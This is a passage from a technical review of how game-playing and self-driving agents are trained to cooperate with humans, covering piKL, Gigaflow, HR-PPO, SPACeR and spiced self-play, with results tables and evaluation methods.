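The researchers recruited 56 people of varying skill through social media and Hanabi forums. Each played one game with the new agent, one with an agent trained as the best response to an ordinary clone, and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. All players were anonymous, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were not human. A team that lost all its lives scored 0. The table gives the average scores.

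| Participants | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Both agents did better than the human experts with beginners and intermediate players, while experts did best with one another. Each pairing played only one game, so these averages are imprecise. The new agent's overall lead over the human experts is 2.6 points, but the standard errors of the two averages are 1.5 and 1.3, so the lead could be due to chance. Its lead over the clone-trained agent is even smaller.

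Hu and colleagues suggest that experts do well together because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. These conventions may be a handicap with a beginner, who doesn't know that a hint is supposed to convey more than its literal meaning. The agents learned from games on Board Game Arena, where experts are less common, so they had more chance to learn how ordinary players behave.

The training data may not be the only reason agents did less well with experts. Fukushima and Puphal found that even clones trained on games from a community that teaches conventions kept the common ones but lost those, such as the finesse, that distinguish people from the off-belief agents. An agent anchored to a clone can easily lack the same conventions.

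In a second study, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and scored perfectly in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23 per cent with the clone-trained agent. Neither difference quite reached significance (p = .097 and p = .058). The evidence that human data helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the extra search and penalties help. The method also needs a lot of data, since its clone learned from about 235,000 games.

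### Diplodocus and its range of player types

Bakhtin and colleagues' Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, also uses piKL. It plays a version of the game without conversation, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves, such as supporting a neighbour's army.

Using a single λ treats everyone as balancing habit and advantage in the same way. Diplodocus instead models each player with a λ drawn at random from a range of values, typically 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. These are smaller than in Hanabi because Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1. If one move is worth 0.05 more than another, a λ of 0.1 multiplies the better move's relative odds by about 1.65, a λ of 0.01 multiplies them by about 150, and a λ of 0.0001 makes the better move practically certain. The range is in effect a population of partners, from players who follow human habits to players who nearly always choose the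 best move. Diplodocus itself normally plays with the lowest λ, but it treats the other players' λ as varying.

This also makes the agent less likely to count on blunders that a clone makes but most people would avoid.

Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. They tested two versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of λ, a best response to a clone, and the self-play agent DORA. An average player would score about 14 per cent. The ranks below come from Elo ratings, which allow for the strength of opponents, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

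| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament results don't show whether Diplodocus plays better than the best response to a clone or the best human players. In a larger set of games against other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent and the best response to a clone scored 18 per cent, all with standard errors of about 1 percentage point.

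Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played in each. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional while another called it very weak. They agreed more about DORA, which they said started conflicts with several neighbours at once without seeming to account for retaliation. One expert said it failed to allow for "vindictiveness", which a player who always chose the best move would not show.

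Later in 2022, Meta's researchers extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate. Their program, Cicero, used piKL to predict the other players' moves and plan its own. A language model trained on human games then wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game.

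## Driving learned from simulated traffic alone

Diplodocus and Cicero learned from large collections of human games, but one of the most successful driving projects used no recordings of people. A team at Apple trained a driving policy entirely through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reported that the policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. Self-play agents in Overcooked and Hanabi coped badly with strangers, partly because their training partners all behaved alike. In Gigaflow, the partners are copies of one network, but each copy has different priorities.

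### How one network becomes many drivers

Every road user in Gigaflow, from a pedestrian to a lorry, runs the same small network. At the start of each episode, the simulator gives each agent a random size, destination, response to the controls and set of reward weights. Reaching the destination or a waypoint earns 1 point. Two of the penalties are

crashing: −(α + 0.1v), with α drawn between 0 and 3

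crossing a red light: −β, with β drawn between 0 and 1

where v is the agent's speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs 1 point if α is 0 and 4 points if α is 3.

The technique is called reward conditioning, and it works as follows.

1. The simulator draws an agent's weights and keeps them fixed for the episode.
2. The network receives those weights as inputs, along with the agent's size, its goal and its view of the road.
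3. The simulator uses the same weights to calculate the agent's reward.
4. PPO updates the shared network with every agent's experience, so the network learns which behaviour pays best for each set of weights.

Suppose a driver is about to reach its destination and can either pull out now or wait 10 seconds for a safer gap. In training, a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so waiting reduces the reward for arriving by about 0.033 points. A driver that crashes receives the penalty and also loses the point for arriving. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, a driver with α at 0 should pull out if the risk of a crash is below about 1 in 60, and a driver with α at 3 only if it is below about 1 in 150. If the network did not receive the weights, it could only learn the best behaviour for the average driver, and every driver would accept a risk of up to about 1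 in 110.

The same calculation explains why some agents break traffic rules. At an empty junction with 10 seconds of red light left, an agent gains by running the light only if its β is below 0.033, which is true of about 3 per cent of drivers. The designers kept red lights to 10 seconds or less so that most drivers would have no reason to run them. Other weights control how much comfort, staying in lane and driving in the right direction matter to an agent. A few agents will drive against the traffic.

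An agent can see other vehicles' positions and speeds, but not their goals or reward weights, so it has to be ready for any kind of driver. Yu and colleagues gave their Overcooked partners hidden rewards for a similar reason, but in Gigaflow the learner has such rewards too. The designers also made up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and had up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. They left these agents' experience out of the network's updates, so that it learned to avoid erratic drivers without learning to imitate them.

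### 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. Some skills appeared late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. Agents in the far lane usually failed to get through after 5 billion training steps, but all of them got through reliably after 100 billion.

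Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy on three benchmarks. CARLA is a driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes recorded in real traffic. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

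Each earlier program was trained or designed for one benchmark, so one policy beating them all is impressive. But the policy rarely encountered anything like a human driver. CARLA's cars follow scripts, and versions of the Intelligent Driver Model control the cars in nuPlan and Waymax. The nuPlan test is also easy. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92.1 on it.

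The policy drove for an average of 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million km, before it crashed or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. However, every other vehicle in the test was a copy of the policy, with its weights set for safe driving. The test also left out the random disturbances used in training and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the policy than it was. The result therefore shows that these agents rarely crash when driving with one another in these conditions, but not how often they would crash among people.

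Vinitsky, who worked on Gigaflow, made a similar point in the Interconnects interview. He described the result as human-level driving without human data, then cautioned that researchers have only limited ways to measure human-level driving in simulation.

Gigaflow also gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used a policy trained in much the same way to teach a second policy to drive from camera images. The first policy took the place of the human expert in DAgger. After some adaptation to real images, the best version of the second policy scored 38.5 in a photorealistic simulator, compared with 38.1 for the best model trained on human driving.

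### Does variety in the rewards matter?

Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play drivers with fixed rewards for 100 billion steps. The drivers almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but caused them at least ten times as often among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. Longer training did not reliably help, and a more detailed reward did not close the gap. Part of the difference may be that the unfamiliar traffic was harder, since rule-based planners that had never trained in either kind of traffic also scored lower in it.

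These results suggest that Gigaflow's success did not come from scale alone. Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning, but point out that designers still have to choose the range for each weight. Those choices can have surprising effects. The "cautious" setting of their own conditioned policy crashed slightly more often than the "normal" one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic is dangerous.

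### Why roads may be easier than card games

Vinitsky also attributed Gigaflow's success to the institutions, laws and norms that constrain human driving. These leave fewer ways to drive than one might expect, so an agent that learns to drive well on a normal road will end up doing much of what people do.

To see how this could work, suppose the corridor has arrows painted on its floor, and anyone who walks against them loses a point. Separate training runs would then all settle on the same side, and so would people. Gigaflow's reward for driving in the direction of the lane has the same effect. Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agents settled on different sides of the road in different runs, but Gigaflow's agents don't have to choose a side because the map gives the direction of each lane. Training included mirror images of the maps, so the policy could not simply memorise one side.

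This argument applies only to conventions built into the map or the reward. It doesn't cover who goes first through a gap, or whether a driver stops for someone waiting to cross. Copies of one network can converge on behavior in these situations that no person would expect.

### Repeating the approach in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to put a self-play policy in a real car in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes their first attempt. They followed Gigaflow's general approach, including random reward weights, but changed much of the rest.

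| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Training map | Variants of eight CARLA maps | The city of Tartu |
| Length of lanes | 136 km | 436 km |
| Adjustable numbers in the model | About 6 million | About 0.6 million |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 57 or 630 years |
| Graphics processors | 8 | 1 |

The team trained two kinds of network. The networks scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's standard test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. On Waymax, they scored 94 and 96, and Gigaflow scored 99.

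The low CARLA scores make the policies look more dangerous than they were. The second network, a Transformer, hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. It lost most of its points for breaking rules, and CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car. The researchers reviewed 110 of its red-light violations and estimated that 84 per cent occurred because the two simulators define the offence differently. In those cases, the car had crossed the line legally, but the light turned red before it was fully inside the junction.

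In the other 16 per cent, the policy had learned to drive around the simulated stop line through the oncoming lane. The line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty. Gigaflow's reward for red lights seems to have been very similar, yet its policy ran hardly any red lights, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The policies also relied too much on other drivers to give way. Sometimes a policy pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and braked. The other car braked too, and neither moved. CARLA's scripted drivers did not make room, although a copy of the policy might have.

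Tests on the Tartu map show how such habits can develop. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road, timed to collide if neither slowed down. Copies of the policy controlled both cars, and they never crashed. But in 59 per cent of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way, which is the opposite of the rule. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome in only one scene. The agents reliably avoided one another, but a person on the main road would not know to stop.

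The agents' behaviour around pedestrians was also inconsistent. They stopped for someone waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the agents let the pedestrian go first in 85 per cent of scenes, usually by passing behind. They did better with lanes, turning from the correct one in 127 of 128 scenes.

The reward weights produced different kinds of driver. 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one driver from the tenth with the lowest crash penalties, compared with about 19 per cent expected if the weights made no difference. So the policies' problems with traffic rules were not simply due to a lack of variety.

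Gigaflow and the Tartu policies differed in so many ways that the gap in their scores can't show which differences mattered. Gigaflow had trained on variants of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had never seen them. The Tartu researchers suspect this is why their cars sometimes stopped halfway round tight turns. The Tartu agents also received no penalty for passing a stop sign, because the city's map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Gigaflow's paper gives conflicting accounts of whether its agents received one. Model size made little difference in the Tartu team's early experiments, but they could not test it at anything close to Gigaflow's scale.

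The study therefore doesn't refute Gigaflow's results, but it shows that agents can learn to avoid most collisions through varied self-play on a realistic map without learning the rules of the road.

### Separate rules for cars, cyclists and pedestrians

Pedestrians in Gigaflow steer and accelerate like very small cars, and their goals lie on the road. In October 2026, Chang, Wu and colleagues introduced more realistic pedestrians in *SHRED*. These can turn on the spot or stop at once, head for places along crossings and road edges, and lose points for walking elsewhere in the road. Cyclists get a bonus for riding near the edge. Cars keep most of Gigaflow's rewards, but the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is twice that for hitting another car. All three types share the part of the network that processes the scene, but each type has its own parts for memory and choosing actions.

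On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. The gain is small compared with the range between road users that never move, which score 0.50, and the real recordings, which score 0.72. On a later version of the test, SHRED scored slightly higher than two self-play methods that do use human data.

A more informative comparison comes from within the study. Giving all three types the same rewards and the same way of moving lowered the score on the later test from 0.721 to 0.686 and made cars less realistic. This was a severe change, because every type then moved like a pedestrian. But sharing only the way of moving lowered the score by just 0.003, and sharing only the rewards lowered it by 0.007, so the two seem to matter mostly in combination.

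Cars also drove better after training with more realistic partners. Chang and colleagues trained another policy that controlled only cars, among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On 80 difficult scenes with hazards such as jaywalkers and roadworks, it scored 54.2, while SHRED scored 67.5. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the gap was smaller, with SHRED scoring 70.1 and the cars-only policy 66.7. Training among pedestrians and cyclists with more realistic bodies and goals seems to have helped SHRED's cars, even though those pedestrians and cyclists had not learned from recordings of people.

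### Human knowledge in the rewards

Cornelisse, Vinitsky and colleagues object that this kind of training replaces human data with human labour. They count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow, in addition to the randomisation, and call the approach labour-intensive and brittle. Someone who knows how people drive has to decide, for example, that a car should stay near the centre of its lane or that braking harder than 3 m/s² is uncomfortable.

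Chang and colleagues also used Waymo's recordings of real traffic to set the sizes of SHRED's road users and the limits for comfortable movement. The comfort data made little difference, because the limits for cars were the same as Gigaflow's and the final training run did not use the limits for cyclists and pedestrians.

Vinitsky accepts that some of this is unavoidable. A stop sign is a human invention, and agents can't learn what it means by trial and error unless the reward includes it. But the rewards contain much less than a recording of traffic does. No term in Gigaflow's reward describes how to merge several lanes into one, when to make a three-point turn or how to get past a stopped car, yet the agents learned to do all three. The objection therefore weakens the claim that agents can learn to drive without human knowledge, but not the claim that they can learn without human demonstrations.

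The objection is stronger in practice, because a reward covers only what its designer thought of and managed to define. The Tartu team could close the red-light loophole by penalising cars for driving through the junction while the light is red. Giving way is harder to reward, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. They suggest that agents may have to learn this from human driving.

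## Driving learned in simulation and held close to human data

Recordings of real traffic show who gives way at a junction, which the Tartu team had no general way to compute. Since 2024, researchers have tried to combine such recordings with self-play. They train a driver with copies of itself and penalise it for departing from a model of recorded driving, much as piKL did in Hanabi and Diplomacy. Those games had large collections of human play, but in driving even half an hour of recordings made a difference.

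### A penalty for unusual driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky called their 2024 method Human-Regularized PPO, or HR-PPO. Its anchor policy was the clone described earlier, which had learned from 30 minutes of driving and reached fewer than half of its destinations. The new agent practised in the same 200 scenes, with copies of itself driving every car. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing else. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared, so it could no longer earn the point. Training minimised

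loss = (1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × KL(τ‖π)

where τ is the anchor, π is the agent's policy and λ was 0.06.

The divergence here takes the two policies in the opposite order from piKL's formula. Suppose people yield at a junction 90 per cent of the time. An agent that always yields has a divergence of only 0.11 in piKL's order, but an infinite one here, because people sometimes don't yield and the agent always does. The penalty therefore makes the agent give some probability to every action the anchor might take.

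The table shows the results in 10,000 unseen scenes.

| | Reached destination among copies | Collided among copies | Reached destination among replayed drivers | Collided among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty barely changed how often agents succeeded among copies of themselves, but it nearly halved their collisions with replayed drivers. It helped most where paths crossed, though more than 70 per cent of the recorded cars never crossed another's path. When paths did cross in the training scenes, ordinary self-play agents collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time. HR-PPO agents, which were trained with the penalty, collided only 5 to 8 percentage points more often than they did among copies.

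Agents trained with the same penalty among replayed cars collided with those cars in 11.4 per cent of cases, less often than agents trained in self-play, but they reached fewer destinations. When the researchers reviewed HR-PPO's failures, they attributed about 35 per cent to poor anticipation of the recorded drivers and a similar share to unreachable destinations or other errors in the data.

### How a flawed anchor can still help

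HR-PPO reached far more destinations than the clone it was anchored to, so the penalty did not drag it down to the clone's level. A single decision shows why. Suppose action a is worth Q(a), and the agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π)

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that Q(a) + λτ(a)/π(a) must equal the same number, c, for every action. Rearranging gives

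π(a) = λτ(a) / (c − Q(a))

where c takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an example with λ at 0.06.

| Action | Value | Anchor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 60% | 74% |
| Go first | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| Drift off the road | 0 | 20% | 1% |

The agent loses a full point for leaving the road, which easily outweighs the penalty, so it mostly avoids the anchor's mistake. Yielding and going first are worth the same, so the agent chooses between them in the anchor's three-to-one ratio.

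A 1 per cent chance is still high for a car that makes ten decisions a second. With the divergence in piKL's order, the chance in the same example would be about 1 in 70 million. The higher chance may explain why HR-PPO agents left the road more often as λ increased, and slightly more often than ordinary self-play agents when driving among replayed drivers (9.3 per cent against 7.0). But HR-PPO agents had also learned to ignore much of the error in their data. When the recorded actions were replayed in the training scenes, cars left the road more than 12 per cent of the time, because the researchers had to infer those actions from imprecise positions. HR-PPO agents left the road 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

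### A large imitation model as the anchor

A good clone might help more than a poor one. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used one of the most realistic traffic models available, CAT-K, a version of SMART trained further in closed loop. CAT-K takes in the whole scene, while the agent observes only what is within 50 metres. CAT-K is too slow to drive large amounts of simulated traffic, but in training it only has to score the agent's choices, and afterwards the agent drives without it.

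SPACeR uses the scores in two ways. It rewards the agent for actions that are likely under CAT-K, and it applies a KL penalty, in the same direction as piKL's, when the agent's probabilities depart from CAT-K's. Only the penalty made much difference. If people yield 60 per cent of the time, an agent maximises the reward by always yielding, but minimises the penalty by yielding 60 per cent of the time. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching a destination slightly improved realism.

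The table shows, for each method, a standard score for how closely its simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic and how many scenes it can simulate per second on one graphics processor.

| Method | Realism | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 22.5 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 22.5 |

SPACeR is more realistic than SMART but less realistic than the model it is anchored to, and it runs about nine times as fast as either. Its network has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million in CAT-K. It also collided and left the road less often than either imitation model.

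The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. The researchers replaced CAT-K with a much smaller model that scored 0.636 for realism, and the resulting agent still scored 0.732. The HR-PPO agent in this comparison did worse, although its anchor, a clone, had learned from the full training set. That clone received only the information available to its agent, so the information an anchor receives about the scene may matter more than its size.

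Chang and colleagues want such agents as traffic for testing self-driving software. They scored 38 driving programs in three kinds of traffic, made up of replayed cars, CAT-K's cars or SPACeR's cars. The scores from SPACeR's traffic agreed less with the replay scores than those from CAT-K's traffic did. The researchers take this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more, but it could also happen if SPACeR's cars behaved less like people.

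### Half an hour of recordings and 63 years of practice

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues returned to small clones with a much faster simulator. The new agents practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, compared with 140 million steps for the 2024 agents. This training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The method, spiced self-play, has two steps.

1. Train a clone on the movements of the car that carried the sensors, then freeze it. The researchers made four clones, from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving.
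2. Train a new policy from scratch with PPO, using copies of it for every road user. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The loss also includes 0.075 × KL(τ‖π), calculated in the situations that the agent itself gets into.

They then tested the agents among replayed drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards that vehicle. This excluded cases in which a replayed car hit the agent from behind or from the side.

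| Method | Recorded driving imitated | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART with closed-loop training | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

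Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the imitation model's rate. More data had no clear further effect on these collisions, since the differences among the last three spiced results are within their margins of error.

With ten minutes, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose because those that were not the agent's fault went from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent. Perhaps the agent slowed down where the recorded driver had not, and the replayed car behind drove into it. Such a collision does not count as the agent's fault, but a sudden stop can cause a crash on a real road too.

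The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23 per cent without an anchor to 2 per cent with one. Serious injury becomes much more likely above that level.

Much of the improvement seems to come from driving more slowly. Agents without an anchor reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, and anchored agents took 64. In training, a reward lost 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, so arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 was worth 0.53. Nothing in the reward discouraged speeding. The anchor reduced the average error relative to the recorded car from 13.3 metres to 5.6 along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 metres to 1.3 sideways.

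A penalty for speeding might therefore have brought some of the same benefit without any recordings. The researchers compared their agents with self-play under a bare reward, not with a policy like Gigaflow's, whose designers tuned rewards for comfort and lane-keeping. The study shows that a little data can improve on a bare reward, but not whether data works better than careful reward design.

### Practice in fewer places

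Cornelisse and colleagues also varied how many scenes the agents practised in. The table shows at-fault collisions with replayed drivers in the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths.

| Practice scenes | No anchor | 30-minute anchor | 3-hour anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
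| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The 30-minute anchor helped more than the 3-hour one in every row, most clearly with 10 and 100 scenes. This is odd because the 3-hour clone drove better on its own, completing 54 per cent of drives among replayed cars without incident, compared with 37 per cent for the 30-minute clone. The researchers do not explain the result, and since they list only one random seed, it may partly reflect luck in training.

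The number of scenes mattered far more than the anchor. Each scene supplied a map and the recorded starting point and destination of every road user, so it carried information about human traffic even without a clone. At nine seconds each, 50,000 scenes come to 125 hours of recordings, while the "30 minutes" refers only to the driving that the clone imitated.

The 52 days include repeated traffic. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report building the Waymo dataset from 574 hours of recordings. They put 70 per cent of these in the training set and cut each 20-second training clip into seven overlapping windows. The 52 days therefore contain only about 17 days of distinct traffic, which is still roughly 800 times as much as half an hour.

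The advantage over the imitation model also shrinks in these harder scenes. SMART caused collisions in 2.7 per cent of them, about the same as the agent with the 30-minute anchor. But that agent completed 93 per cent of its drives without incident, compared with 43 per cent for SMART.

### Why so little data may be enough

If everyone in the corridor keeps to the same side, a single recorded pass is enough to show which side, but far too little to teach an agent to walk. Spiced self-play appears to work the same way: the agent learns to drive through practice, and the recordings determine which of the workable ways of driving it adopts. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found something similar in simpler games, where adding some imitation to self-play made agents more likely to settle on an existing convention.

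Several results fit this explanation. When SMART learned from the same 30 minutes of recordings, it caused collisions 12.5 per cent of the time, so the recordings cannot have supplied much of the skill. Self-play agents trained without an anchor collided with copies of themselves only 1 per cent of the time, so they had the skill without it. As they trained, their choices moved steadily further from the anchor's, yet they became about as good at reaching their destinations as the anchored agents. Evidently, many ways of driving earn a similar reward, and a weak anchor can determine which one the agents learn.

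But half an hour of human data can only guide agents towards habits that appear in it. At ten steps a second, it provides 18,000 examples of how fast to drive and far fewer of who goes first at a junction. That may be why the anchor changed the agents' pace so much. In situations unlike any in the data, the clone's predictions are unreliable, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards them. Cornelisse and colleagues judged from videos that anchored agents yielded more at junctions, but unlike the Tartu team, they did not measure how often the right car gave way.

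### Drivers who cannot brake

The main results all come from tests among replayed drivers, who never react. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 hard scenes with cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model and could brake for the agent. The anchor helped less in this test, where at-fault collisions fell from 3.8 per cent without an anchor to 2.8 per cent with the 30-minute anchor and only to 3.6 per cent with the 3-hour one. These cars are not much like people either, but the result suggests that part of the anchor's benefit comes from avoiding cars that cannot respond.

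### Who was driving the recorded car?

Each clone in the two studies by Cornelisse and Vinitsky learned only from the car that carried the sensors. That car belonged to Waymo, which develops self-driving taxis. Cornelisse and colleagues state that an expert human drove it, but they cite Ettinger and colleagues, who call the car an autonomous vehicle and do not mention a human driver.

Waymo's *Motion* page describes the dataset as an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving. Waymo's *FAQ* adds that nobody can tell the two apart from the data, so the data are unsuitable for drawing conclusions about how any real vehicle behaves. Waymo's software may therefore have done some unknown share of the "human" driving in the 30 minutes.

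In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) treat the sensor car's driving as mostly autonomous and recorded before 2021. They compared it with robotaxis they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. The Waymo data contained too few short gaps between cars and too little abrupt braking. The cause is uncertain because the two sets of recordings differ in year, place and method, and Waymo's processing smooths out sudden movements. Still, a clone of this car may be calmer than a typical driver, and the anchored agents may have learned some of their caution from an automated driver.

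This weakens the claim that the agents drive like humans, since the researchers measured that partly by comparing them with the sensor car. The collision results still stand, because most of the replayed cars in the tests belonged to other people, and the anchored agents hit those cars less often.

One remedy is to imitate the surrounding cars, but the sensors recorded their movements less precisely. In the 2024 study, a clone trained on randomly chosen surrounding cars reached its destination 48 per cent of the time when it drove the sensor car, compared with 73 per cent for the usual clone.

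### One anchor for every driver

Even with purely human recordings, a single clone mixes drivers who always go at a junction with drivers who always yield. The penalty pulls the agent towards that mixture. Every car in training also follows the same policy, so the agent never practises with someone much more timid or aggressive than itself. The network in spiced self-play has inputs for λ and for the size of each reward, but the researchers kept them fixed. Varying them could produce a range of drivers, as random reward weights did in Gigaflow and a range of λ did in Diplodocus.

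Another approach sorts the recorded drivers first. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of motorway traffic, which cover every car in view. They measured the share of time each car spent at low, medium or high risk, based on its distance from the car ahead and how fast it was closing the gap. A clustering algorithm then divided the drivers into 7,776 normal, 2,297 cautious and 7 aggressive.

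For each group, they inferred a reward that would explain how its members drove. The method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …)

where each f measures something about the trajectory, such as speed, acceleration or distance from the car ahead. The algorithm adjusts the weights, θ, until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible compared with alternatives from the same starting point. Finally, the researchers trained one policy per group, with copies of it driving every car.

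The policies behaved differently. On unseen recordings, the cautious one collided in 3 per cent of cases, the normal one in 7 per cent and the aggressive one in 14 per cent. But seven cars are very few to infer a style from, and the aggressive group's inferred reward penalised speed more heavily than the other two did, which is hard to reconcile with the label. Wang and colleagues propose mixing the three policies to create calmer or riskier traffic for testing self-driving cars, but they did not train a new driver in such traffic.

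## How human-likeness and robustness to strangers are tested

Cautious and aggressive simulated drivers are useful in a test only if real drivers behave like them. Nobody has an accurate model of a person for either training or testing an agent. The problem is more serious in testing, because an inaccurate model can make a bad agent look good.

Researchers use five main kinds of test.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
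|---|---|---|
| Cross-play | The agent does not rely on conventions peculiar to its own training run | Whether people share the habits that all the runs have in common |
| Scripted or held-out partners | The agent copes with behaviour that the designer chose | How often people behave that way, and what else they do |
| Human proxies | The agent works with the habits in a set of recordings | How it does with people who adapt, or who differ from those recorded |
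| Distributional realism | The agent's own speeds, distances and collisions occur about as often as in recordings | How it responds to someone unlike the people recorded |
| Trials with people | How well these people did with the agent | How others would do, or the same people after more practice |

Distributional realism measures whether an agent behaves like a person, while the other four measure whether it works well with a partner. In the corridor, the copying agent works well with both left-keepers and right-keepers without behaving like either.

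Scripted partners can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, argue that replayed cars make real drivers seem too aggressive because the replayed cars never change course, while cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating. An agent that pushes in front of others may therefore fail among replayed cars and pass among rule-based ones. Distelzweig and colleagues tested with more varied partners, some aggressive and some cautious, but found scenes in which these cars did not fully behave as intended.

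### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo's challenge, which began in 2023, is the standard test of realism for simulated traffic. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic. They submit 32 different versions of the next eight seconds, each covering every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start. The recording contains only one continuation, and a driver who turned left might have turned right. The score therefore measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, based on the 32 versions.

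For each road user and each measure, such as speed, the organisers sort the simulated values into bins. The share of values in a bin serves as the probability of a recorded value that falls there. The likelihood score is

m = exp[ (1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ) ]

where xₜ is the recorded value at step t, p(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in its bin, and T is the number of steps.

Suppose there are three speed bins and four steps. The recorded car waits for two steps, moves slowly for one and drives fast for one.

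| Simulated traffic | Stopped | Slow | Fast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits about as often as the real car | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.350 |
| Seldom waits | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.132 |
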